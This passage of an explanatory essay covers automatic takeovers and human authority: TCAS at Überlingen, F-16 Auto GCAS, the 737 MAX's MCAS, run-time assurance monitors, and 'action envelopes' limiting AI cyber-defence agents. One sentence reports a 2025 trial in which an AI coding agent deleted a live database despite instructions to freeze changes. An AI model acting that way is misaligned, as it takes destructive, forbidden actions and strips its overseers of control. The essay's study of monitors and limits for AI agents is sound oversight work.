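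The BFU found that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed beneath it. Both plans were adequate, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

TCAS had a weakness. It could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite, but only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and did not meet the conditions. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol found that it would have produced a reversal. The reversal would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it.

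The rules also did not tell the Tupolev crew clearly whom to obey. Under international guidance, nothing in the TCAS procedures was to prevent pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manuals described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in the international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently. The Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, while the Tupolev pilots had received only theoretical training.

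The Tupolev's pilot in command acted quickly enough, choosing between the two instructions within a few seconds, but he had no time to find out why they disagreed. An aircraft that automatically followed TCAS would probably have prevented the collision, but so would a clear rule, known to both crews, that a TCAS advisory overrides a controller. The BFU argues that following the advisory without delay is the only procedure compatible with the design of TCAS. Pilots would still fly the aircraft, but TCAS would in effect determine whether it climbed or descended. Überlingen is therefore stronger evidence for giving one source clear priority than for letting a computer fly the aircraft.

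### Why people might still need the final say

Inagaki and Sheridan's model covers only situations that its designers have classified in advance. Suppose a tyre lies in the road and the driver swerves into the next lane, where a faster car is approaching. The computer correctly classifies the lane change as unsafe, and hard protection stops it. In the model, this counts as an accident prevented, even if hitting the tyre is worse than forcing the other car to brake. The pilots Billings described, who had to exceed their aircraft's normal limits to avoid a collision, had a similar reason for wanting to override the software. Soft protection would let the driver swerve, but it would also let through some drivers who had failed to look.

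Sensors also fail, and a system that only warns leaves a person to judge whether the warning is right. This protects against faulty sensors if the person has other evidence and time to use it, as a pilot does early in take-off. It gives little protection when the person knows only what the machine reports. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had the final say but almost no way to check the computer.

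People who expect a machine to save them may also become less careful or lose their skill. In Japan, regulators worried that drivers would stop watching the road if cars could avoid every collision automatically. According to Inagaki, Japanese carmakers as of 2011 therefore designed emergency braking to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. A national project on safer cars also recommended in its guidelines that drivers be able to override assistance systems.

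Inagaki thinks the worry that drivers will rely too much on emergency braking may be exaggerated. He distinguishes overtrust, which is wrongly believing that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, which is acting on that belief. A driver who relies on cruise control can relax for hours. A driver who relies on an emergency brake saves only a few seconds of effort and risks death, so Inagaki doubts that many would do it. But a driver who trusts the brake could look at a phone for the whole journey, and so benefit long before any emergency. Inagaki's argument shows that drivers have little reason to rely on the brake once an emergency has begun, but not that they will keep watching the road beforehand.

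The remaining objection is that if a car refuses to change lanes, the driver may still have to answer for the consequences. Billings considered it unfair to give people responsibility without power. Inagaki and Sheridan apply much the same principle to the opposite case, arguing that when a person has too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame them merely because they had full authority on paper. Both arguments suggest that responsibility should fall on whoever could have changed the outcome, so designers who give authority to the machine cannot assume that the person remains responsible.

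Billings's exceptions suggest that command covers the task as a whole. If so, emergency braking can belong to human-centred automation, because the driver chooses the route and speed and soon regains control. Hard protection is more difficult to reconcile with the driver's command because it overrules a decision the driver has already made, whereas an emergency brake usually acts because the driver has not made one in time.

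## What makes an automatic takeover safe enough to use?

In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip its F-16 fighters with software that takes the controls without asking the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, reports in *Auto GCAS* that such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have blacked out in a tight turn. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that found such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for a total of 28 seconds, during which a warning is useless.

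### How Auto GCAS takes over

1. **Predict the path.** The software keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
2. **Compare it with the terrain.** It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a digital map on board.
3. **Wait.** As long as the recovery path would clear the ground by a set margin, it does nothing.
4. **Recover.** When waiting any longer would use up the margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity.
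5. **Return control.** Once the aircraft is out of danger, the pilot has it back. The pilot can also override the system.

The software waits because it cannot detect the pilot's intentions, and a pilot diving at a target may be on exactly the same path as one who has blacked out. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on the system, told Aviation Today in 2018 that extensive testing had put the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds. If the pilot has done nothing by then, it is reasonable to assume that something is wrong. The figure applies to fighter pilots who are already flying the aircraft. The average driver in the takeover experiments needed longer than that just to start braking or steering.

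Aviation Today reported that the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by September 2018. In later, undated totals, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The F-16 had started to recover by itself when he came round and pulled up harder.

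### Why avoiding nuisance comes before avoiding the ground

The system has three requirements, which FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, gives in order of priority:

- **Do no harm.** If the software cannot verify the aircraft's orientation, for example, it switches itself off so as not to fly the aircraft into the ground by mistake.
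- **Do not interfere.** It stays out of the pilot's way unless a collision is imminent.
- **Avoid collisions.**

The design priorities for an automatic ground collision avoidance system put avoiding collisions last. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, rank preventing nuisance above recovering the aircraft. This is because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then protects nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that a version that intervenes early could prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions but annoys half the pilots into switching it off. It would then prevent only 49 per cent. A version that intervenes later might prevent 90 per cent if every pilot left it on.

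The ranking cannot be absolute, because a system that never acted would never be a nuisance but would prevent no accidents. It does mean that the software should do nothing when in doubt. The F-16's system follows this rule, and according to the FAA VAIL Project, the aircraft had had no accidents of this kind in the eight or more years since the Air Force installed it.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance activations, on its recoveries resembling what they would have done themselves, and on training that showed them it was reliable.

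Altunkaya and Ozkol take from earlier research a formal definition of a nuisance-free manoeuvre as one that is "timely and aggressive". It has two conditions:

minimum of |*h*<sub>aircraft</sub>(*t*) − *h*<sub>terrain</sub>(*t*)| = *h*<sub>buffer</sub>

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = its maximum or minimum allowed value, for at least one control *i*, until the closest point.

Here *h* is height, *t* is time during the manoeuvre and *u<sub>i</sub>* is a control input, such as how hard the aircraft pitches up. The first condition means that the aircraft comes exactly as close to the ground as the buffer allows, and the second means that it recovers as hard as it safely can. If the buffer is 50 metres, a recovery that clears the ground by 200 metres began too early. A gentle recovery that clears it by 50 metres also began too early, because a harder pull could have begun later.

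The definition is useful because engineers can test a manoeuvre against it. But it leaves out the pilot, who might have been about to pull up anyway. It also allows no margin beyond the buffer, so the buffer has to be larger than any error in the map or the predicted path. Altunkaya and Ozkol's own design avoided the ground in 499 of 500 simulated dives. They add that a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

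### Auto GCAS for small aircraft

Private pilots fly into the ground too, often in aircraft that cannot recover as sharply as a fighter. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

*v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) ÷ ((*n* − 1) × *g*),

where *v* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *n* the strength of the pull in g and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 140 metres if it pulls at 5 g but about 550 metres at 2 g, so it would have to start about four seconds earlier. Certified autopilots generally pull at less than 2 g. Light aircraft have the advantage of flying more slowly, which lets them turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives the software a choice of climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. It can then wait until the last of these escape routes is about to close.

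A study for the FAA examined how to certify such a system. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, base the timing on available reaction time, the time a pilot has left to recognise the danger and start a recovery. They begin with the rules of thumb of Air Force flight testers:

| Time left to react | Flight testers' view |
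|---|---|
| More than 8 seconds | Routine, low risk |
| Less than 4 seconds | Medium risk |
| Less than 2.5 seconds | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 seconds | Needs a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery |

These figures are for attentive crews who are expecting the manoeuvre, and nobody has validated the risk levels statistically. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to act with 4 to 10 seconds left. Acting that early is sensible for someone who needs longer to react, but it weakens the inference that Auto GCAS relies on in the F-16, because a pilot who has done nothing with eight seconds left may not have needed to act yet.

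They also propose how often the system may fail, borrowing the limits set for TCAS:

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Wrong activation that creates a risk of collision, while cruising | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| The same, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

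LeClair and colleagues define a nuisance activation more narrowly than most writers. They use the term only when the system works as designed but acts too early or unnecessarily, and nothing bad follows if the pilot doesn't intervene. If a fault makes the system act, or if the result could become dangerous unless the pilot intervenes, they call the activation erroneous and set stricter limits.

Even the limit of 1 in 100,000 hours is less strict than it looks. American private flying had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, so a system that barely met the limit could create a risk of collision about as often as fatal accidents of every kind already happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of those accidents are collisions with the ground and that the system prevents them all. It would prevent about one accident in a million hours but act dangerously ten times in that time.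 Pilots would have to correct more than nine of those ten mistakes for flying to become safer.

LeClair and colleagues judge the system's overall effect with a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the system is in use divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it cannot prevent, collisions it acts on but fails to prevent, and collisions it causes. A ratio below one means the system makes flying safer.

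Testing a system against such limits is hard. LeClair and colleagues report that a prototype based on NASA software caused little nuisance in 61.3 hours of flight tests. But even 61 hours with no nuisance activations would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 20 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without one. LeClair and colleagues recognise that flight tests alone are unlikely to be enough, and recommend adding many randomised simulations.

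Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested NASA's software on a larger scale, with less reassuring results on unnecessary takeovers. The software prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then tested it on recordings of over 8,000 ordinary flights, totalling more than 3,000 hours. It would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of those flights, or roughly 0.8 flights per hour flown.

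Many of these activations were near airports, where the limit for cruising does not apply. Pilots descend to the ground deliberately when they land, so the software has to recognise a runway and avoid taking over. It sometimes failed to do this, for example when pilots practised touching down and taking off again. At least one false activation came from errors in the recorded heights. Even if some of the others did too, many pilots would have been tempted to switch off the version that Hook and colleagues tested.

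### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 a Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today that the company saw no safety benefit in an automatic ground avoidance system for airliners. Boeing's philosophy was for the pilot "to remain in full control" during such manoeuvres. Yet its 737 MAX, in service since 2017, already had software that could push the nose down without the pilots' instruction, and one of these aircraft crashed the month after the spokesperson's comments.

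The software was MCAS, which Shneiderman cites as an example of excessive automation. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, explains that the aircraft's larger engines tended to lift its nose further when it was already flying nose-high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a single sensor's reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

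On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The left one was a replacement that had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). More than 20 times in about the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew brought it back up. They did not fully counter the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

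A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After MCAS had activated several times, they used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently also disconnected the motor, in March 2019, but only after MCAS had left the aircraft pointing too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was connected again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

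Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but Boeing had assumed they would do so quickly. House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts faulty assumptions about pilots' responses among the causes of the crashes. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives the Indonesian investigators' figures, which differ slightly from the committee's:

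| Response to an unwanted MCAS activation | Seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | 3 | NDTV |
| Assumption in US federal guidelines | 4 | House Transportation Committee |
| Crews of the two Lion Air flights | About 8 | NDTV |
| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator | More than 10 | House Transportation Committee |

The test pilot described the result as "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

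The assumption also affected the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it had concluded pilots could react within four seconds. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in World of Aviation, linked the incorrect assumptions to the decision that a single sensor was acceptable. Boeing was in effect relying on the pilots to make up for the lack of a second sensor.

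Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but only to the stabiliser moving by itself. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate these effects. The Lion Air crew had to interpret several symptoms amid a stream of radio calls, rather than the one clear symptom that pilots faced in Boeing's tests.

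### Run-time assurance

The NASA software for small aircraft follows a more general design called run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complicated controller and replaces its output when a safety limit is about to be crossed. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It has four parts:

- an *untrusted controller*, which does the job well but is too complex for anyone to verify;
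- a *backup controller*, which may perform worse but is simple enough to verify;
- a *monitor*, which checks the state of the system;
- a *switching condition*, which determines when the backup takes over.

Suppose that a machine-learning program drives a delivery robot along a loading platform at 2 metres a second. The backup controller can only brake, and slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second. It therefore needs

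2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop.

The monitor measures the distance to the edge of the platform ten times a second. Between checks the robot can travel another 0.2 metres, and the measurement may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The switching condition is therefore

measured distance to the edge ≤ 2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.3 metres.

If the monitor finds the robot 2.31 metres from the edge, it lets the learning program continue. By the next check the robot may be only 2.01 metres away, allowing for the error, but it can still stop. The robot stops in time whatever the learning program does, so nobody has to understand how the program works.

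That is true only if the assumptions hold. On a wet floor the brakes might be half as strong and need 4 metres to stop the robot, so it would go over the edge even though the monitor and the backup had both worked as designed. The engineers could assume the worst floor and switch at 4.3 metres, but the robot would then stop unnecessarily on dry days, which is the nuisance problem again.

Auto GCAS has a similar structure, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The monitor predicts the recovery path, and the backup flies it. The switching condition is that this path is about to cut into the buffer, so nobody has to predict what the pilot will do.

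The design needs a safety limit that software can compute from measurements, and a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor triggers it. Many AI tasks have neither. When an AI agent answers customers' letters, no sensor measures how close a draft is to misleading someone, so there is no equivalent of the 2.3 metres. Stopping may not be safe either. Halting an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could leave orders missing from both the old database and the new one. Some parts of such jobs are easier. Software can add up an agent's payments and block any that would exceed a limit, although the limit does not show whether the permitted payments are sensible.

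### Automatic emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar takeover of this kind. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, estimated in 2025 that it reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent for cars of the 2015–2017 model years and 52 per cent for those of 2021–2023. The versions that detect pedestrians reduced the crashes they are meant to prevent by only about 9 per cent. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and can step into the road at the last moment, so the computer may have less time and poorer evidence.

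Automatic braking systems also sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. In 2022 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Honda after hundreds of drivers complained of these false stops. The complaints don't show how often false stops happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. The rate matters because false stops can far outnumber the crashes prevented, as in the earlier model of warning and braking.

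In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. As issued, it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour. It also includes tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. A car could pass these tests and still brake for no reason once a month. Regulators would need records from everyday driving to find out, much as Hook and colleagues needed thousands of ordinary flights.

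### Conditions for a safe takeover

Auto GCAS and MCAS both act without the pilot's approval, and pilots can override either. They differ in the conditions under which they act and in what happens when they are wrong.

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful sensor data | The system switches itself off | It acted on one sensor, even when the other disagreed |
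| When it acts | An alert pilot would already have acted | The pilots could be flying normally |
| After it acts | It returns control | It could act again after five seconds |
| What the pilots knew | They knew the system was there | Most did not |
| A wrong activation high above the ground | The aircraft climbs | The aircraft descends |

Good sensor checks would probably have done the most to prevent the two crashes, because software can easily detect a disagreement of 20 degrees between sensors. Boeing has since redesigned how MCAS uses the sensors, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. The new version compares both sensors, does not act if they disagree too much, and activates only once each time the nose rises too high, so it does not depend on anyone reacting to a faulty reading within four seconds.

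The direction of a mistake matters because it determines how much time people have to correct it. If Auto GCAS pulls up by mistake at a safe height, the pilot is annoyed but the aircraft is farther from the ground. MCAS moved the aircraft towards the ground, so each mistake left the crew less time to work out what was wrong. Emergency braking falls between the two, because a false stop may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous in front of a lorry.

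LeClair and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that designers must show that a system prevents collisions and also look for collisions it could cause in otherwise safe flight. They want the autopilot to limit how sharply it moves the aircraft, whatever the collision software commands, so that one fault cannot push the controls to their limits. The pilot must also get a distinct alert and be able to disconnect the system immediately.

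An override still takes time to use. In clear daylight a pilot can see that a pull-up is unnecessary, but in cloud the pilot first has to compare several instruments. Designers should not count on pilots to correct a wrong takeover within seconds unless they have measured how long pilots take with all the alarms sounding.

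## Can people set the limits in advance and leave the moment to the machine?

An F-16 pulls up by itself at a point that engineers chose years before the flight. They had time to test that choice, discuss it with pilots and change it, which nobody could do in the last 1.5 seconds. One proposal for keeping people in command of fast machines is therefore to treat setting these limits as the human decision, and to make it with the care that there is no time for in the moment.

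Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that people can oversee an AI system when they design it, while it runs or when they inspect its results. A person with two seconds to decide will rarely know enough to recognise a mistake. Setting limits a month earlier gives them time to learn what they need, but they can then no longer intervene in the individual case.

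### The action envelope

Ghanem (2026) calls a set of such limits an action envelope in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on generative models in software security. An accountable person defines which actions a machine may take at speed and sets bounds on them. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions without asking, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

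The last rule means accepting some losses. If the only way to stop an attack on a company were to wipe a computer immediately, the attack would succeed.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom a machine should have with a given action: how much harm a mistake would do, whether people can undo the action, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can manipulate the information behind it. Ghanem measures urgency as the time available divided by the time a competent person needs for a review. If an attacker will finish in 30 seconds and an analyst needs ten minutes, the ratio is 0.05. Whenever the ratio is below one, a person cannot review the action in time to approve it, so the choice is between an envelope and no automation.

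Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five, because an error that can be undone causes only limited loss. But the detailed rules are looser than the definition, because they also allow an urgent action that is hard to undo if an independent check can establish that it is right. This difference matters far more for weapons than for office computers.

Auditing a sample of actions afterwards can be more thorough than approving each one beforehand. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions a week and a company has 1,000 minutes to review them. It could spend one minute deciding whether to approve each action, or let them all proceed and examine 50 of them for 20 minutes each. Ghanem predicts that the audit would catch more errors at high volume, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. An audit comes too late for people whom a mistake has already harmed. It helps mainly by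 showing that the limits need changing.

### A defender that may isolate but not delete

Suppose a company lets an AI program defend its 400 office computers. If a computer seems infected, the program is allowed to cut it off from the network for 15 minutes, but not to delete anything. (These figures are invented.) An infected computer that sends out 100 megabytes of files a second will send 60 gigabytes in the ten minutes an analyst spends on the alarm. If the program isolates the computer after one second, the computer will have sent 0.1 gigabytes. A false alarm disconnects one employee for 15 minutes.

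Deleting the data might destroy the only copy of someone's work, and there is no hurry to do it, because an isolated computer cannot send files anywhere. The program had one second to act, but isolating the computer gives people 15 minutes to find out whether it really is infected.

The company's head of security has to choose at least five things:

| Choice | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
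| Scope | Office computers only, no servers | A false alarm that stops a service customers use |
| Rate | At most three isolations in any 15 minutes | A faulty update that makes every computer look infected |
| Duration | 15 minutes | An employee who loses a day's work to a false alarm |
| Expiry | The connection returns unless an analyst extends the isolation | A computer that everyone forgets about |
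| Rollback | The program saves the old network settings and can restore them with one command | An isolation that nobody knows how to undo |

These settings depend on one another. An analyst who needs ten minutes for each alarm can finish only one before a 15-minute isolation expires, so checking three simultaneous isolations takes three analysts. If isolations lasted 30 minutes, the same three people could check nine, but each false alarm could disrupt an employee's work for twice as long. A head of security who sets the rate without counting the analysts will run into the throughput limit again.

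The most awkward choice is when, or whether, a restriction should expire. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an autonomous defender, notes that lifting a restriction early lets the attacker back in with a stolen credential, while keeping it in place does more and more harm. In the example, an attacker who knows the rule need only wait 15 minutes and hope that no analyst looks. The company could instead keep a computer isolated until somebody releases it, but then a false alarm on Friday evening might last until Monday. These two defaults, like levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation, differ in what happens when the human does nothing.

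*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a stricter design for rollback. When the program works autonomously, it can take only reversible actions, and it has to write a script for reversing each action it proposes. It also tries the action on a simulated copy of the network, in case the suspect machine is, say, the only server that translates internet names into addresses.

Written instructions are not enough to enforce such limits. Ghanem recalls a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to freeze changes. The vendor responded by separating live data from test data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. In the example, the program should not have a password that lets it delete files.

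Even well-built limits can leave something out. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under declared conditions. Its limits for a cyber-defence program cover the equipment the program may touch, the times at which it may act, the sensitivity of the data and the responses it may use. In one hypothetical case, staff are moving files to a new system with approval. The program detects a server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does when it encrypts them, and isolates the server, which cuts off a service for customers. The log is complete, an operator can override the program in time and the rollback works. But the limits did not account for the planned move, because nobody had given the program the company's schedule of changes.

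### Missiles at sea

Navies have set such limits for decades. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second will reach a ship 90 seconds after it appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away, and several may come at once. Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers, can therefore engage targets automatically if they meet criteria the ship's commander approved beforehand.

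Under a hypothetical rule, the system might fire at anything that is within 20 kilometres, flying below 100 metres, approaching faster than 250 metres a second and not answering a request to identify itself. An airliner at 10,000 metres is too high to meet these conditions, so any decision about it stays with the crew. A friendly fighter coming in low and fast with a broken transponder meets all four, and the system would fire at it.

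The value of the rule therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, as it did for Patriot in Iraq. Far out at sea, during an attack, hardly anything except a missile may fit the rule. A commander can allow for this by switching on the automatic rules only when an attack is likely, so when to use an envelope is as important as what is in it.

A missile launch cannot be reversed, although a crew may have a few seconds to destroy the missile in flight. The launch therefore fails Ghanem's basic condition for an action envelope. It could qualify only under the looser rule, and only if the sensors can identify the target reliably enough. Navies accept the risk because a ship may be sunk while its crew waits to be certain.

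### Power lines in 2003

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and has a circuit breaker cut the line off when they cross a threshold. A short circuit can wreck equipment, so the relay and breaker often disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second, before a person could react. Engineers choose the thresholds long beforehand, and relays everywhere clear faults without anyone approving each disconnection.

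Many relays do not detect a short circuit directly. They divide voltage by current to get the impedance, which falls sharply when there is a short circuit nearby. Suppose that a relay cuts off its line below 70 ohms:

| Condition of the line | Voltage (volts) | Current (amperes) | Impedance (ohms) | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Does nothing |
| Short circuit | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | Cuts the line off |
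| Heavy load after other lines have failed | 180,000 | 2,600 | 69 | Cuts the line off |

The line in the last row has no fault, but it is carrying more current than usual at a lower voltage because neighbouring lines are out of service. An overloaded line heats up over minutes, so the operators might have had time to reduce the load. But the relay disconnects the line first, its current moves to other lines, and their impedance falls in turn.

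Something like this happened in the blackout of 14 August 2003. Layton, in an engineering course on the event, says the last chance to avert the cascade was at 16:05:57, when the Sammis–Star line in Ohio failed. Many of the key lines that went out in the next five minutes had impedance relays that were responding to overloads rather than faults. The blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

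The relays followed their settings, but the settings relied on a measurement that did not distinguish a fault from an overload. People had not done well with the slower part of the job either. The investigation report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists among the causes that operators lacked tools to see the state of the system. It also finds that the industry had not consistently used the protection technology available to slow or stop a cascade. The blackout is weak evidence that people should take over the relays' work. The thresholds needed to reflect the condition of the grid as well as each line.

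### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within half a minute of the first large disconnection. The official investigation took nearly a year. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on its findings from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
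|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts near Granada disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

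The voltage was too high. Many of the generators had been holding it down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. When one disconnected to protect itself, the voltage rose further and pushed others past the thresholds at which they disconnected too.

In a simplified example, five plants disconnect at 430, 432, 434, 436 and 438 kilovolts, and each loss raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts. If the voltage rises from 429 to 430, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 432 and disconnects the second, and so on until all five are disconnected and the voltage is 440. If every plant had waited until 440, none would have disconnected. Each threshold looks reasonable for the plant it protects, but together they let a rise of 1 kilovolt disconnect all five.

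Some of the real thresholds broke the rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, says that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Near Granada, the protection acted on the voltage measured on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. The main grid was then at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range of 380 to 420, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

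Even full compliance would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A chapter of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) records that the voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

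Both countries also had automatic defence plans, which disconnect customers when there is too little generation. The plans worked as intended, and Power Magazine reports that the panel found they met the applicable requirements. But their designers had planned for a falling frequency, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high.

Spanish grid operators switched shunt reactors by hand. These large coils can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E says that about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. Some of the rest was off because operators had disconnected it minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

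People could not act in time, so the response depended on machines with poor settings. The panel's proposals would still leave the fast decisions to machines. It recommends that grid operators check generators' protection settings, switch reactors automatically and update the defence plans to deal with fast changes in voltage. It also wants them to investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before those settings contribute to a crisis. Such investigations are essentially the audit part of an action envelope.

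Limits for AI agents can interact in the same way. If the company in the earlier example ran 50 copies of its defender, each allowed to isolate three computers, one shared mistake could cut off 150 of the 400 computers in a quarter of an hour. A rate limit protects the company only if it applies to all the copies combined.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that people can control a machine that acts alone on limits set long before. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on what it meant. They propose two conditions for such control.

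- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and they have made that process their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond the individual to include machines and the organisations that run them.

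Neither condition requires anyone to intervene in real time. Suppose the head of security exempts the computers in the company's medical room, because losing them for 15 minutes could hurt someone. From then on, the program leaves them alone. Nobody is present when the program decides, but its behaviour follows from her reasons. If she also knows how often the program is wrong and accepts that she will have to answer for it, both conditions hold.

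A person at the controls may satisfy neither. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say, but the system was not tracking the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly. The crew probably also did not understand how often the software made such mistakes. The theory explains why a veto that nobody can use adds little control and why a well-designed limit can add more.

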